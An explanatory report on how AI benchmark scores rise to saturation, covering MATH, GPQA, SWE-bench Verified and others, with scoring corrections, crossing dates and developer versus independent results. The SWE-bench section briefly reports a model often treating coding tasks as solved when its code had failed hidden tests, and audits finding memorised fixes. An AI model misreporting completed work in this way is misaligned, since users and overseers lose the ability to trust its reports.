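# How AI benchmark scores rise from near zero to saturation across model generations

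## How the climb from first successes to saturation is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Well-documented examples are MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software), FrontierMath (mathematics up to research level) and the three ARC-AGI tests (abstract puzzles and games). Typically, the first models fail nearly every task, a later model solves a few, and eventually the best models solve almost all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that top models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer separate them.

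The length of that climb matters because a low first score may be an early warning. If a score of a few percent usually turns into dependable performance within a year, anyone who sees the first successes has about a year to prepare. Whether the first successes or the final gains matter more depends on the task. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts an autopilot, where the last fractions of a percent may be decisive, with scientific discovery, where even rare success could be transformative.

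### What a score counts

On most tests the score is the share of tasks solved. GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so a score of 39% means about 175 right answers.

A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so evaluators often run a test several times and average the scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects and runs benchmarks, repeats GPQA often enough to keep a score's standard error to around 2 to 3%. But a model that averages 50% may always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, or it may solve each task on about half its tries. The difference matters a lot to someone who wants to give the model a particular job.

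Scores also depend on settings. Many models let the user choose how much computation they spend before answering. Epoch AI's combined index of AI capability uses each model's highest score across such settings, according to its *Included benchmarks*. That captures the upper end of what a model can do, which may be more than a user gets by default. Another practice is to pool results. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* includes a count of the problems that models had already solved, and such a count can be well above any one model's score on a single run.

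Scoring on ARC-AGI-3 is the furthest from a simple share of tasks completed. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, and ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, awards points for efficiency. For each level of a game, the testers record how many actions a typical first-time human player needs. An AI system that finishes the level in the same number of actions earns 100%, one that takes twice as many earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels also carry more weight, so a system that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 66.7% on it. A system that took ten times as many actions as the human player on every level would finish every game and still score 1%, so the scores below 1% that frontier systems received in March 2026 do not mean that they finished fewer than one level in a hundred.

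### Floor, ceiling and the corrected score

Raw percentages from different tests are hard to compare because the tests have different floors and ceilings. The floor is the score a system gets without the skill being tested. It is about zero on tests where the model must produce its own answer, but 25% on GPQA, where a model can guess from four options per question. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) give the example of a test with two equally common answers, where the floor is 50%. They add that the ceiling, the highest score a fully capable system could get, may be below 100% because some answers in the key are wrong.

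Rescaling removes both distortions:

corrected score = (raw score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The formula assumes that a model knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the sound questions and guesses at the rest. Its raw score is then the floor plus *k* times the distance from floor to ceiling, and solving for *k* gives the formula. *GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023), which introduced the test, reported a score of 39% for its strongest system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the corrected score is (39 − 25) / 75, or about 19%. A model that knew 84 of the 448 answers and guessed blindly at the other 364 would, on average, get 91 of those right by luck, for a total of 175, or 39%. The raw score alone would therefore make GPT-4's command of the material look about twice as great as it was.

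A model that can rule out two of the four options will score above 25% by guessing on questions it cannot answer, and the formula counts this as partial knowledge. Some models score below chance in Epoch AI's own runs because answers in the wrong format get no points.

A benchmark's floor is easy to work out in advance, but its ceiling usually becomes known only later, when somebody audits the answer key. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of FrontierMath's problems and allowed for 10% to be safe. It now estimates that the first version had errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which make up most of the test, and in 40% of those in the hardest tier. The ceiling for Tiers 1 to 3 is therefore about 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 70% after correction. Where nobody has measured the ceiling, a corrected score adjusts only for the floor and probably understates what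 the model can do.

### Why odds suit the two ends of the scale better than percentages

Percentages also compress the two ends of the climb. This is clear from the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 50% means odds of 1 and 80% means odds of 4. Going from 2% to 10%, from 50% to 84%, or from 90% to 98% multiplies the odds by a little over 5 each time. On an ordinary chart, the middle stretch rises 34 points, while the other two rise only 8 points each and look like a slow start and a stall. Yet a model that moves from 90% to 98% has cut its failures from ten in a hundred to two.

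Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve, on which equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success by equal factors. If that holds and capability grows steadily, a score should take as long to rise from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%. Actual records can be compared with this baseline.

It is only a baseline. Lewis grants that a model scoring 50% has twice the odds of success of one scoring 33%, but denies that it is therefore twice as good at the underlying skill. He also points out that other curves can fit the data just as well. His objection matters for claims about how much better a model has become, but much less for questions about dates, since any scale that keeps models in the same order gives the same date for when a score first passed 50%.

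How long the climb takes also depends on how much a test's questions vary in difficulty. When they are all about equally hard, a modest gain in capability lets a model answer most of them, whereas a wide range of difficulty makes the score rise gradually. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests using its capability index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but only about 13 on the first ARC-AGI test. A fast climb may therefore be due as much to the test as to the models.

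Measurement is also least precise at the two ends, where nearly every task is too hard or too easy. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay built on Epoch AI's index, calculates that on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a score of 50% determines a model's capability to within 0.75 index points either way, while a score of 95% leaves a margin of 4. The calculation assumes equal noise at every score. Real scores scatter less near the ends, so the margin of 4 is probably too wide, but the true margin at 95% is surely still larger than at 50%.

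### Three dates and a count of generations

The frontier score is the best score any model had reached by a given date. Three dates then mark the climb: the days on which the frontier score first passed 10%, 50% and 90%, corrected wherever the floor and ceiling are known. In odds, each of the two steps is a factor of nine. A mark at 10% is safer than the very first success, because on a test of a hundred tasks a score of 1% or 2% may rest on a lucky guess. The raw scores that match these marks differ widely between tests:

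| Corrected score | Odds | Raw score on GPQA (floor 25%, ceiling taken as 100%) | Raw score on the first version of FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 (floor about 0%, ceiling about 57%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 32.5% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 62.5% | 28.5% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 92.5% | 51.3% |

GPT-4 already scored 39% on GPQA when the test came out in November 2023. The date when models reached 10% therefore falls before the test's release, and an interval measured from the release is a minimum.

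Frontier scores jump each time a model sets a record, and a single jump can take the score well past a threshold. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) notes that on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over very long inputs, all earlier scores were under 40% when Anthropic reported 80% for Claude Mythos. Dates are also imprecise, because a developer may announce a score before the public can use the model, and evaluators may test a model long after its release. These errors amount to weeks or a few months.

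Counts of generations are much less precise because they depend on which releases are included. Here, a generation is one step from a developer's flagship model to its successor, including point releases. By this definition, OpenAI's step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 took seven weeks, from March 5 to April 23, 2026. Epoch AI, however, put GPT-5's progress in context by comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4, and GPT-4 with GPT-3. That treats GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a single step, although OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 in between.

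Version numbers are a commercial choice and reflect the work behind a model loosely at best. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 the company did not fully retrain its base model, the network produced by the first long training run on text. A count of new base models would therefore skip GPT-5 through GPT-5.4. A higher number also doesn't always mean a bigger training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the final training of GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor's, though the total was probably higher when OpenAI's experiments are included. Outsiders often cannot check these details. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* notes that OpenAI did not disclose GPT-5.5's architecture, size or training data. Elapsed months are therefore a more precise measure of a benchmark's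 climb than the number of model generations.

### When a test counts as saturated

Researchers use at least three definitions of saturation, and on the same test they can give quite different dates.

The simplest measure is a fixed threshold. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks and counted a benchmark as saturated once a model reached 80%, which had happened on 27 of them. Others use 90%. A threshold is easy to apply, but on raw scores it means different things on different tests. A score of 80% on GPQA is 73% after correcting for guessing, and even a perfect mathematician could not reach 80% on the first version of FrontierMath.

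AI scores are also measured against human performance. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* sets the human score at zero and the first AI score at −100, so AI matches human performance where its line crosses zero. The human score on GPQA is hard to establish. Rein and Bowman's experts, who held or were working towards doctorates in the relevant field, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Corrected for guessing, 65% becomes 53%, which leaves nearly half the scale above it. Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), both expert checkers had to answer a question correctly, and most non-experts had to get it wrong, for it to be included. The 65% comes from the full set, so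 it doesn't measure how experts would do on Diamond, although Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* quotes it when describing the subset.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, reject the human yardstick for a different reason. Models that have all passed the human score may still differ from one another, in which case the test is still useful for comparing them. They call a test saturated when the differences between the top models are within statistical noise and their scores are close to the ceiling. If only the noise condition holds, they call it stagnation, which a better kind of model may end. In practice they estimate the ceiling from the highest score anyone has reached, so their saturation index can be high even when models have only stopped improving on the test.

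GPQA Diamond meets both conditions. *GPQA Diamond*, an archived results page from the evaluation company Vals AI, showed the top three models at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% in September 2026. First and third place differ by one and a half questions out of 198, which is less than the sampling error of a single run at that level, about three questions or 1.5 percentage points. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* dated GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release.

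Loss of separation between models is the definition closest to what "saturation" means, but its date depends on which models a researcher compares and how noisy the test is. The 90% crossing is easier to date, but a test can still be somewhat useful when it happens. On GPQA, the crossing is at a raw score of 92.5%, about three points below the highest score recorded by Vals AI.

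## The score records of MATH and GPQA

For several years, AI companies reported MATH scores when they announced new language models, and from late 2023 many also reported GPQA scores. In these announcements, scores on both benchmarks rose from at or near the floor to saturation.

### MATH, from 7% to the mid-90s

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. Level 1 is typical of the opening questions of the AMC 8, one of the easier contests, while level 5 matches the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem has a single short answer, such as 2/3, which a program compares with the answer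 key. Guessing scores about zero.

The first models solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the test problems, and none solved more than 15% of those at the easiest level. The top score went to a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Hendrycks and colleagues had first trained it on Khan Academy exercises and millions of computer-generated problems. GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large, scored 5.2% without this training. The team also gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and made arithmetic errors on the other two.

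Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect larger models to close this gap. They calculated that if accuracy kept rising with size at the same rate, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, and they called for new algorithms instead. Their GPT-2 scores roughly reproduce this estimate. Increasing the model's size fifteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. Another 33 points would therefore take 26 more tenfold increases, to about 10^35 parameters. A straight line in percentage points is a pessimistic assumption for scores near zero, where progress adds few points. But extrapolating the same two scores in log-odds still gives about 10^19 parameters, billions of times the size of GPT-2.

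The straight-line forecast was not far off for the effect of size alone. It gives about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM, a Google model of that size, scored 8.8% in 2022. That was only two points above GPT-2, though PaLM was 360 times as large. The comparison is not exact, because PaLM saw only four worked examples before each problem, while GPT-2 had trained on MATH's own training set.

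Different training data broke the trend. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., June 2022) introduced Minerva, a set of PaLM models trained further on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics, with the formulas kept intact. The largest model solved 33.6% of the test problems with one attempt at each. The smallest, with about 8 billion parameters, solved 14.1%, more than a PaLM model over sixty times its size.

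Minerva also wrote out its working before answering. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that their models did worse when they did this. Those models could produce coherent steps but could not use them.

Lewkowycz and colleagues had the largest Minerva model answer each MATH problem 64 times and took its most common final answer, which raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%. Voting helps because correct attempts usually give the same answer, while incorrect ones are spread across many. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the key, even if the reasoning was poor.

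The frontier score thus passed 10% and 50% in the same paper, 15 months after the test came out. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the test, had said that even 40% would be impressive for a machine. The date for 10% is slightly late, though. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, which OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1%, so somebody could have reported a score above 10% before June 2022.

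General-purpose models took longer to reach 50%. Google's *Gemini* (2023) compares several of them using the same format of four worked examples. GPT-3.5 solved 34.1%, GPT-4 52.9% and Google's Gemini Ultra 53.2%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did slightly better without voting than Minerva had by voting over 64 attempts.

By then a specialised system was far ahead, solving 78% of a representative subset of the test. OpenAI described it in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, published on 31 May 2023. The company's researchers collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions and used them to train a reward model, a second network that grades solutions. Rewarding each correct step during training worked significantly better than rewarding only correct final answers.

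The company's general models took about another year to get close. *simple-evals*, a public collection of tests and results that OpenAI updated until July 2025, lists MATH scores of 64.3% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, 73.4% for the April 2024 version and 76.6% for the first GPT-4o in May 2024. A frontier score can therefore be much higher than the scores of the models ordinary users can get.

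The last large jump in MATH scores came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o scored 60.3%, an early version of o1 called o1-preview scored 85.5% and o1 itself scored 94.8%. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length before answering. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The company reported that o1 had learned to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck, and that its performance rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. It also wrote that recent models did so well on MATH that the benchmark was no longer useful for distinguishing them.

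### The change of test set and the size of the o1 jump

The 94.8% is not strictly comparable with Minerva's 50.3%, because from o1 onwards OpenAI used MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, instead of the full 5,000. According to *simple-evals*, the smaller set has the same distribution as the original, so it should be equally hard on average. The main drawback is that its scores are less precise. Near 95%, the sampling error of a single run is about 1 point on 500 problems and 0.3 points on 5,000.

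The starting point has a larger discrepancy, since OpenAI gave GPT-4o 60.3% in the o1 announcement but 76.6% in *simple-evals*. Sampling error on 500 problems is only about 2 points at that level, so the smaller test cannot explain a gap of 16. The cause is probably a difference in prompts, marking rules or versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI warns in *simple-evals* that scores are sensitive to prompting, and its figures there for three versions of GPT-4o range from 68.5% to 76.6%. The jump to o1 was very large from either baseline, multiplying the odds of success by about 12 from 60.3% or by between 5 and 6 from 76.6%.

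Marking also became more lenient over the years. Hendrycks and colleagues compared answers as text after standardising a list of common variants. Lewkowycz and colleagues used algebra software that recognises 1/√3 and √3/3 as the same number. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* describes runs in which a language model judges whether two answers match. Each change accepts some correct answers that an earlier marker would have rejected, so better marking explains part of the long rise. Its effect must be small compared with a rise from 7% to 95%, but it could matter when two models are a point apart.

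After o1 there was little left to gain. In *simple-evals*, o1 scores 96.4%, OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scores 97.8%, and the smaller o4-mini reaches 98.2% at its highest setting. On Vals AI's *MATH 500*, last updated in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads with 96.4%, followed by Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT-5 with 96.0%. These scores are one problem apart on a 500-problem test, which Vals AI has also retired. Wrong entries in the answer key may account for some of the remaining failures.

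The average score had hidden a long tail of difficult problems. As scores on the full test neared saturation, Epoch AI ran models only on the 1,324 level 5 test problems, because those were not yet saturated. Problems harder than MATH's stayed difficult even longer. *HARP* (2024) introduced a set of competition problems in six levels of difficulty. It cites a developer-reported MATH score of 86.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved 58.1% of the new problems overall and 9.6% at the hardest level.

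### GPQA, from the first scores to saturation

GPQA took much more work to make than MATH. Rein and Bowman's team had specialists write questions in their own fields. Other specialists in the same field answered and reviewed the questions, and skilled people from other fields tried them with unrestricted use of the web. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, said in a podcast that the builders had experts try each other's questions to check, for example, that the chemistry questions really were hard for physicists.

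Skilled non-specialists with a search engine scored 34% on GPQA, according to Artificial Analysis, or 12% after correcting for guessing. At the start of the record, GPT-4 scored 19% on the same corrected scale, and specialists scored 53%.

Later scores are for GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset. The table lists the main record scores. Most of the scores come from the models' developers, including the Claude figures in *simple-evals*, which OpenAI took from Anthropic's reports.

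| Date | Model | Raw score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 (full GPQA set) | 39% | 19% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 42.5% | 23% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | 34% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | 46% |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | 70% |
| April 2025 | o3 (highest setting) | 83.4% | 78% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87.5% | 83% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% | 91% |
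| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 95% |

The largest step again came with o1. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 50.6%, o1-preview 73.3% and o1 77.3%. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions and found that o1 outscored them. According to a news report quoted by Human Progress, the experts scored just under 70%. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve.

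The average hides different results in the three subjects. From GPT-4o to o1, the raw score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. After correction for guessing, physics had reached 90% in September 2024, while chemistry had barely passed 50%. A plausible explanation is that physics questions depend more on long calculations, which reasoning training improves, while chemistry and biology questions depend more on knowing facts. The figures fit this explanation but do not prove it, and each is based on only part of a set of 198 questions.

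Voting over 64 attempts added 5.5 points to GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond and 0.7 points to o1's, much less than it had added to Minerva's score on MATH. GPQA questions have only four options, so wrong answers are more likely to match, and a model that lacks a fact may choose the same wrong option nearly every time.

After o1 the score rose in smaller steps, through o3 and the 86.4% that *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Independent reruns support this part of the record. Epoch AI tested eight models on GPQA Diamond and compared its results with the developers' scores. It got 84.5% for GPT-5 where OpenAI had reported 85.7%, and 87% for Grok 4 where xAI had reported 87.5%. The largest gap, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was 2.8 points, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. Epoch AI's scores have an error of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could miss small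 exaggerations, but it rules out large ones. GPQA's multiple-choice format probably helps, because marking it is much less open to dispute than marking MATH.

On a corrected scale, the 90% mark is at a raw score of 92.5%. The first score above it in the list kept by There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools, is OpenAI's 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, dated 11 December 2025. This assumes a ceiling of 100%. If the ceiling is really 96%, roughly the best score so far, the mark drops to about 89%, still above every score in the table from before December 2025. Scores therefore crossed the mark between July and December 2025, even if some of the questions are flawed.

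The crossing date fits Burnham's date for GPQA's saturation, the winter of 2025. He acknowledges a big spike around o1 but notes that some supposedly hard mathematics tests were completely saturated when o1 came out, while GPQA was not. He attributes this difference to the effort that went into GPQA's questions. He may well be right, although the next comparison suggests that GPQA scores also started climbing later than MATH scores did.

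OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, lists a score of 96.0% for the new model, or about 190 of the 198 questions. The five other recent models in its table, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, score between 92.6% and 95.3%. The best and worst of the six models are about seven questions apart.

### Why GPQA's climb looks shorter

Scores on MATH took 42 months from the test's release to reach 90%, and scores on GPQA took 25. The comparison is biased towards a shorter time for GPQA, because models were already more capable when it was released. The first models tested on MATH scored near zero, but GPQA came out eight months after GPT-4, so its record is missing the start of the climb.

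Comparing the same models on both tests is fairer. GPT-4 solved 52.9% of MATH and had a corrected score of 19% on GPQA. OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% on MATH and 70% on GPQA. Models therefore passed both 50% and 90% later on GPQA, but the rise from 50% to 90% took a similar time on each test, with 18 months on MATH (GPT-4 to o1) and 15 months on GPQA (o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro).

Even on one test, the choice of which systems to include can move a date by months. Minerva reached 50% on MATH in June 2022 by voting among several answers to each problem. If only general-purpose models answering in one attempt count, the date is nine months later, when GPT-4 was released in March 2023.

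### What caused the jumps

A list of scores and dates shows which models led and by how much, but not why they did better, because developers changed several things at once. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI introduced large-scale reinforcement learning and gave the model more time to think, and the o1 announcement does not separate the effects of these two changes on the MATH and GPQA scores.

Minerva is the clearest exception, since Lewkowycz and colleagues compared models of the same size. At 540 billion parameters, the added training on mathematics raised the score by 24.8 points, and voting added another 16.7. But the added training changed both the kind and the total amount of text the model saw.

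*simple-evals* allows a weaker comparison, between o1 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after a larger ordinary training run without o1's reasoning training. GPT-4.5 scored 87.1% on MATH and 69.5% on GPQA, against 96.4% and 75.7% for o1. Reasoning training therefore looks like an advantage, but GPT-4.5 was also far ahead of GPT-4o, whose best scores are 76.6% and 53.1%. Without o1, both records would probably have kept rising, but more slowly.

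Krakauer (2026), who fitted growth curves to both records in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also notes that AI labs optimise their models for known benchmarks. Some of the rise may therefore reflect preparation for these two tests. MATH comes with 7,500 training problems for practice, so practising competition mathematics is legitimate, but it makes the score a poorer guide to mathematical ability in general.

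### The crossing dates

The table gives the dates when the frontier score first passed each mark, using raw scores for MATH and scores corrected for guessing for GPQA. Different developers held the frontier at different times, so the frontier models don't form a single series of generations. The table therefore counts the steps in OpenAI's line of models, which has scores on both tests throughout.

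| | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the test | March 2021 | November 2023 |
| 10% | June 2022 (Minerva) | Before release (GPT-4) |
| 50% | June 2022 (Minerva with voting) | September 2024 (o1-preview and o1) |
| 90% | September 2024 (o1) | December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Months from 10% to 50% | 0 | At least 10 |
| Months from 50% to 90% | 27 | 15 |
| OpenAI generations from 10% to 50% | 2 | At least 3 |
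| OpenAI generations from 50% to 90% | 3 | 4 or 5 |

On MATH, OpenAI's models passed 10% with davinci-002, 50% with GPT-4 and 90% with o1. GPT-3.5 came between the first two, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o between the last two. On GPQA, GPT-4 was already above 10% and o1-preview passed 50%. Four more steps followed o1-preview (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), or five counting GPT-4.5.

The zero-month step from 10% to 50% on MATH comes from one unusually large jump. Among OpenAI's models alone, that step took at least nine months, from davinci-002, which was available by June 2022, to GPT-4 in March 2023. The step from 50% to 90% then took 18 months. If GPT-4's release also marks the 10% date for GPQA, the same two steps took 18 and 15 months there. On these dates, the full rise from 10% to 90% took between two and three years on both tests, at least 27 months on MATH and about 33 on GPQA.

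## The score records of SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench requires a model to change a large piece of software so that it works, whereas MATH and GPQA require a short answer that a marker compares with a key. A model's SWE-bench score depends heavily on the tools it has. The SWE-bench record also covers three different sets of tasks, which makes it harder to interpret than the records for MATH and GPQA.

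### What a model has to do

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Users there file "issues", which report a bug or ask for a feature, and programmers respond with "pull requests", which propose a change to the code. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

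For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the code has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The model writes a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and add. The evaluators apply the patch and run the tests that the human fix had turned from failing to passing, to check that the problem is solved, along with tests that passed all along, to check that nothing else broke. The model doesn't see any of these tests, and its patch must pass all of them to count as a solution. The human fixes are short, about 33 lines in 1.7 files on average, and much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the changes.

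### The first results and what agent software added

In the first experiments, models could not search the code or run it. A retrieval program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote its patch in a single attempt. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved the most tasks, 45 or 1.96%, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31%. The retrieval program was part of the problem, because in almost half the cases it found none of the files that the human programmer had edited. But when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly those files, it still solved only 4.8%.

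Much of the same team then built a better harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. In *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), the model works in a loop: it issues a command, receives the result and chooses its next command. It can search for files, view up to 100 lines at a time and replace a range of lines. If an edit would break the code's syntax, SWE-agent discards it and shows the model the error.

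SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the full test from 1.31% to 12.47%, and Claude 3 Opus's from 3.79% to 10.46%. Each comparison used the same model, so the software accounts for the whole gain. It multiplied the odds of success by about 11 for GPT-4 Turbo and by 3 for Claude 3 Opus, perhaps because Yang and colleagues had designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo. Moving from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus with the original retrieval setup raised the odds less, roughly doubling them.

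On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% with retrieval, 11% with a plain command line and 18% with SWE-agent. More than half of the gain therefore came from letting the model explore the repository and run code, and the rest from SWE-agent's better tools.

SWE-agent's entry on the public leaderboard is dated 2 April 2024. Devin, a commercial coding agent from Cognition, had launched a few weeks earlier with a score of 13.86%, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1, Beats OpenAI's o3*. The frontier score therefore passed 10% about five months after the test came out.

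Other teams kept improving the software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's scores on Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval setup to 28.3% with the agent system CodeR. As of 5 August 2024, the best agents had scored 20% on the full test and 43% on Lite.

### SWE-bench Verified, from a third to 97%

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. One issue reports that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires the program to print a deprecation warning in exact words that the issue never mentions. The maintainers had chosen the wording in a discussion the model could not see.

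OpenAI therefore hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers judging each one. It discarded a task if any of the three found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI acknowledged that this rule was probably overzealous. It released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them with the best open-source harness OpenAI tried.

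The table shows how the record developed from there. The middle column gives scores from the developers or from announcements of their models. The last column gives results from Vals AI, which runs every model in the same simple harness.

| Date | Model | Developer's score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | – |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 49.0% | – |
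| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 95.0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |

Anthropic reported 49% for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 45% for the previous best model. Anthropic's harness had only a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Some runs took more than 100 steps. The company found that the model often treated a task as solved when its code had failed the hidden tests, sometimes because it had fixed a symptom when the code needed a deeper change.

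Scores passed 50% soon afterwards. Maginative lists 50.8% for "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", an informal name for the same updated model, and 51.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in December 2024.

The odds of success on SWE-bench Verified rose about fivefold from August 2024 to May 2025, but only 1.6-fold over the next six months. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the dataset. Its audit found faulty tests and fixes that models had memorised, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Two months later the record jumped to 93.9%. According to AI Tech Connect's *What the May 2026 board actually says* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to pass 90%. Progress had slowed at 80%, well below the highest possible score, though memorised fixes may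 have helped models get past 80%.

The gains in the last year came largely from the longer tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) groups the 500 tasks by how long a developer would need. GPT-5 solved 69% of the tasks overall, including 84% of those under 15 minutes, 65% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 26% of the 42 that would take one to four hours. Claude Opus 5 solved 98%, 97% and 90% of the tasks in these groups. Only three tasks would take more than four hours, so even a perfect score is mostly evidence about short tasks.

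By September 2026 the test no longer separated the leading models. Vals AI scored Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. First and third place were four tasks apart, which is about the sampling error of a single run at that level. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, as it has with MATH and GPQA.

### Developers' figures and independent runs

Developers usually report scores on Verified a few points higher than independent ones. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the directory There's AI For That, lists Anthropic's own score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) gives 76.8% for the same model, close to the 76.4% that Vals AI measured. The gap was 5.9 points for GPT-5 and 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.7.

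Part of the gap comes from the tasks that developers leave out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and that Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Such omissions are common because some tasks do not run reliably on every computer system. GPT-5 solved 74.9% of its 477 tasks, or about 357. Its score on the full set would be 71.4% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 76% if it solved them all. The omission therefore explains at most about 3.5 of the 5.9 points. It probably explains less, since Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks and found that models had already solved 11 of those 16 in at least one run elsewhere.

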